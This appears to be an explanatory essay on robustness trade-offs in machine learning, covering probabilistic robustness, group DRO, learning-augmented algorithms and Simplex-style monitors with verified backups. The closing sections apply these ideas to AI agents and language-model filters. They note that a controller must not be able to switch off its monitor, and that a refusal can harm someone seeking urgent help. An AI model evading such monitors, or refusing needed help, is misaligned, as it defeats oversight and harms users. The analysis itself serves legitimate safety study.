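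Suppose there are 10,000 features, each centre lies one standard deviation from the decision boundary, and ε is half a standard deviation. The best classifier is right on 84.1% of unaltered inputs. An adversary who pushes every input straight towards the boundary reduces this to 69.1%. A random change of the same size is almost parallel to the boundary, and 99% of such changes move the input towards it by less than 0.012 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier therefore passes on 83.9% of inputs.

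If the two classes are equally common, the best classifier is the same in all three cases. The gap vanishes because random changes become nearly harmless when there are many features, not because the classifier has learned to resist anything. Random noise also hardly changes the cat-and-dog classifier's total, but an adversary can easily reverse its answer.

### What the tolerance buys

The table shows Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The largest allowed change was 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST.

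| Photographs | Training | Correct when unaltered (%) | Correct after at least 99% of random changes (%) | Correct under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tail average | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.44 | 89.42 | 2.72 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.19 | 83.82 | 44.89 |
| SVHN | Tail average | 95.00 | 91.74 | 3.11 |
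| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.37 | 96.66 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.16 | 98.34 | 94.45 |
| MNIST | Tail average | 99.32 | 98.54 | 26.03 |

Training on the tail average gave the best protection against random changes on all three datasets, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But it gave no protection against an attacker on CIFAR-10 and very little on SVHN.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later compared 229 models in *PRBench* and concluded that adversarial training usually protects better against random changes too. The disagreement comes partly from scoring. They count only photographs that a model classifies correctly before any change, and they suggest that Robey and colleagues' code was wrong to include the others. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network scored 98.0% on the photographs it had classified correctly, compared with 94.9% for a network trained with simple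 random noise. But before any change, the first network had classified only 83.8% of all photographs correctly, and the second 94.2%. As a share of all photographs, the scores are about 82% and 89%, so the network trained with noise does better.

That comparison used changes of up to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8/255. With random changes four times as large, the order reverses, and the adversarially trained network is right about 80% of the time, compared with about 66% for the one trained with noise. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for heavy noise, even if nobody is attacking.

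Zhang and colleagues also found that tail-average training took twice as long as standard adversarial training, although Robey and colleagues had presented it as needing much less computation. Their tail-average network kept 33% accuracy under one strong attack but 0% under two others, which is what gradient masking would produce.

### A scale from average to worst

Instead of leaving out a fixed share of changes, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, give more weight to the more damaging ones. Their measure for one photograph is

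( E[ loss^q ] )^(1/q)

where the expectation is over random changes. With q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the highest loss. For the 100 changes in the earlier example, it is 0.245 at q = 1, about 3.2 at q = 10 and about 4.8 at q = 100, compared with a maximum of 5.

At high values of q, a few damaging changes largely determine the result, and random sampling tends to miss them. Rice and colleagues use a chain of samples that gradually moves towards changes with a high loss. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, their method gave an estimate of 5.0, compared with 1.2 from random sampling. The table shows their estimates for three networks (lower is better).

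| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained with noise is best at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained one is best from q = 100 upwards. The first and last columns alone don't show where the ranking changes. Training directly for a high q worked on handwritten digits, but the sampling made it too slow to be practical on CIFAR-10.

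Certificates can also allow a small chance of failure. *PROVEN* (2018) assumes that the changes are random noise of a known kind. Allowing a 0.01% chance of error, it certified changes up to 78.9% larger for small networks, and up to 32.8% larger for large ones, than a worst-case method could.

### When there is no adversary

One objection is that an adversary will look for exactly the changes that the tolerance leaves out. If 1% of the allowed changes fool a classifier, the classifier passes with ρ = 0.01. But an attacker who tries 500 random changes has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works, even without knowing anything about the classifier. A much smaller ρ would stop this random search, but it might not stop an attacker who uses the gradient to find a change that works.

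Supporters of probabilistic robustness can reply that many systems have no adversary. This is a good answer for a factory camera that faces dust and sensor noise, provided that the random changes in training resemble the real ones and the failure rate is acceptable. With ρ = 0.01, the guarantee allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses, even on photographs that pass.

The failures also need to be independent. A car that takes 30 pictures a second can recover from an error in 1% of them, because the next picture will probably be fine. But a scratch on the lens alters every picture in the same way. If 10,000 cars each had a different scratch and 1% of scratches hid a particular road sign, about 100 cars would misread that sign every time they passed it.

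The reply fails whenever something selects inputs for their effect on the system, even without malice. For example, a planner does this when it searches for plans that an evaluator will score highly. So probabilistic robustness is a poor standard for the reward models and other helpers that FAR.AI worried about.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Failures can also fall mostly on one kind of person or situation. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over a set of possible distributions of inputs. Group DRO builds that set from groups that the developers define in advance:

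min over θ of max over groups g of E[ loss on group g ]

Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients are adults and 5% are children. Model A errs on 2% of adults and 40% of children, for an average of 3.9%. Model B errs on 5% of adults and 8% of children, for an average of 5.15%. Group DRO would select B, although A makes fewer errors with the present mix of patients. If half the patients were children, A's error rate would be 21% and B's would be 6.5%. B's error rate can't exceed 8% with any mix of the two groups, so B has a worst-case guarantee against changes in the mix.

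In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on three tasks with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training examples show a water bird on land. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions.

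At first, group DRO barely helped on two of the three tasks. A large neural network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero for every group, leaving no worst-off group to favour. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large weights. The network could then no longer fit every example, and group DRO focused training on the group with the highest loss. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO stopped early.

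| Task | Ordinary, average (%) | Ordinary, worst group (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy fell by between 1 and 4 points, and accuracy on the worst-off group rose by between 12 and 47.

Later work got similar results with fewer resources. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, matched the specialised methods by giving small groups or categories more weight, or by discarding examples from large ones. They found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) used fewer group labels than group DRO and outperformed it by retraining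 only a network's last layer on reweighted examples.

The protection depends heavily on the choice of groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that group DRO lowered the worst-off group's accuracy when the data was divided in some ways. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets without giving them group labels, so they could protect only the categories they were predicting. Group DRO still raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 59.9% to 64.5% on average. The methods helped with misleading cues and rare categories, but not when the test contained groups that were missing from training. Models that did better on the worst-off group also tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the cases they assigned to at least one category were wrong.

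The examples within a group can also change between training and testing. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, trained on CelebA photographs in which none of the blond men wore glasses, then tested on blond men who all did. Group DRO's accuracy on its worst group was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% in the usual test. They raised it to 72.1% by also training against small changes to the network's internal representation of each example, with larger changes for smaller groups, and average accuracy fell by only about one point.

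Researchers have begun to use group DRO for language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty so that easy ones do not dominate training. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the data source on which the model does worst keeps changing as it learns, which complicates training. In medicine, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered, because the mix of tests may change with clinical practice.

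### Using a prediction without trusting it

Probabilistic robustness and group DRO both weaken the guarantee or narrow what it covers. Computer scientists have also designed algorithms that use a machine-learning prediction but keep a strict guarantee even when the prediction is wrong. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $b, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost in dollars is the smaller of b and the number of days.

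Without a prediction, the skier should rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. If b is 100, the skier never pays more than $199 when the best possible cost is $100. The cost is always less than twice the best possible, and no rule without random choices can guarantee a single lower factor for every b.

Suppose a model predicts the length of the season. The skier could trust the prediction and either buy on the first day or never buy. If the model predicts 60 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier rents every day and pays $10,000 instead of $100. The ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

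Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, limit how far the prediction can change the skier's behaviour. They use a dial λ between 0 and 1. If the model predicts at least b days, the skier buys at the start of day λb. If it predicts fewer, the skier waits until day b/λ. The cost is then at most

- 1 + λ times the best possible if the prediction is right
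- 1 + 1/λ times the best possible however wrong it is

Suppose buying skis costs as much as renting them for 100 days (b = 100), and λ, which sets how much the skier trusts a forecast of the number of ski days, is 0.5. The skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is at least 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise. The skier then pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most 3 times that cost however wrong it is.

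| Predicted days | Actual days | Cost ($) | Best possible cost ($) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 150 | 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 250 | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The skier has exchanged a guaranteed factor of 2 for limits of 1.5 when the model is right and 3 when it is wrong. If the cost always reached these limits, the exchange would lower the average factor only if the model was right more than two thirds of the time. With λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11, and the model would have to be right more than about 91% of the time.

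The limit on the ratio is lower when the prediction error is small. If the prediction is wrong by η days, the ratio is also at most 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × best possible cost). With λ = 0.5 and a best possible cost of $100, an error of 10 days raises this limit from 1.5 to 1.7. The guarantee holds without any assumption about the model, which could be an untested neural network.

### Why the skier cannot do better

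Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a short proof that no rule without random choices can improve on this trade-off, a result that two earlier papers had also proved. Suppose the model predicts a very long season and the skier buys on day t. If the prediction is right, the skier pays t − 1 + b, while the lowest possible cost is b. To keep the ratio of these costs at most 1 + λ, the skier must buy by day λb + 1.

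But the season might end on day t, just after the purchase. The best possible cost is then t, so the ratio is (t − 1 + b) / t. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the latest possible purchase is on day 51, which gives a ratio of 150/51, or about 2.94. As b grows, this ratio approaches 3. A skier who buys early enough to do well when the prediction is right therefore risks a high ratio if the season ends right after the purchase.

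Choosing the purchase day at random improves both limits. For large b and λ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' random rule has an expected cost of at most about 1.27 times the best possible if the prediction is right and 2.54 times if it is wrong. Without a prediction, the best random rule guarantees at most about 1.58 times. These limits assume that nobody sets the length of the season after seeing the skier's random choice. Wei and Zhang prove that this trade-off is also the best possible for large b.

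How much trusting predictions weakens the worst-case guarantee depends on the problem. Wei and Zhang also study a computer that has to run two jobs of unknown length and minimise the sum of their finishing times. If it alternates between the jobs, the sum is at most 4/3 of the smallest possible. If it instead relies on predicted lengths enough to be optimal when they are right, the sum is at most twice the smallest possible, even when they are wrong.

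*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends the ski-rental limits to networks. The task is to choose points as the network grows, so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. In a star, where all links meet at the centre, choosing outer points one at a time is like renting and choosing the centre is like buying, so the same trade-off applies.

*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that if the skier can buy at any moment, a guaranteed factor of r, where r is at least 2, allows any purchase time between b/(r − 1) and b × (r − 1). With b = 100 and r = 3, the skier can buy at any time from 50 to 200 days, and can choose within this range by maximum, average or tail-average performance. With r = 2, the best possible guarantee, the skier has to buy at exactly 100 days and so can't use the prediction.

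### A learned controller with a verified backup

Control engineers use a similar idea. They let a learned controller run a machine, but add a monitor that checks each action and a simpler backup controller that they have proved safe. If the monitor finds that the next action could put the machine in a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe, the backup takes over. One version is called the Simplex architecture.

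For example, suppose a warehouse cart that must not hit a wall is moving at 4 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. The monitor checks the cart every half second. Before the next check, the learned controller could at worst accelerate the cart to 4.5 metres per second, covering about 2.1 metres. The brakes would then need another 5.1 metres to stop it. If at least 7.2 metres are clear, the monitor lets the learned controller continue. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes at once.

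If the brakes work as the proof assumes, the cart cannot hit the wall whatever the learned controller does, and in an open aisle it moves as efficiently as that controller can make it. But a wet floor could halve the brakes' effect. Stopping safely would then take 12.3 metres instead of 7.2, and the cart might crash even though the monitor worked perfectly. Engineers could assume a wet floor all the time, but the backup would then interrupt the cart more often on dry days, so the stronger guarantee would again reduce average performance.

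For the arrangement to work, engineers have to define failure in terms of things the machine can measure, such as its distance from the wall. They also need a model of how the machine moves, with limits on disturbances and delays, and a proof of which conditions the backup can always recover from. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the machine leaves those conditions, and the learned controller must have no way to turn the monitor off. The machine also needs a safe state to return to, and an aeroplane in flight can't simply stop as a cart can.

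Open-ended language tasks lack most of these things. Nobody has a formula that identifies harmful answers, or a model of what readers will do with them. A monitor for a cart can calculate the last moment at which braking still works, but no similar calculation shows when a conversation has gone too far to correct. Filters on language models resemble a monitor, but they are usually learned systems themselves, with no proof that they catch every failure.

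The backup may not be safe either. Refusing to write a poem is usually safe, but refusing to help someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack may be harmful. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Rerouting a request to an older model gives the user an answer, but nobody has proved that the older model is safe.

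Developers can still build a verified backup for the parts of a task they can define. Suppose a customer service agent can issue refunds, and an ordinary program blocks any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000. If that program is correct and the agent has no other way to move money, the company can lose at most $1,000 a day in refunds, however badly the agent behaves. The limit doesn't stop the agent from giving a customer dangerous advice about repairing a gas heater.
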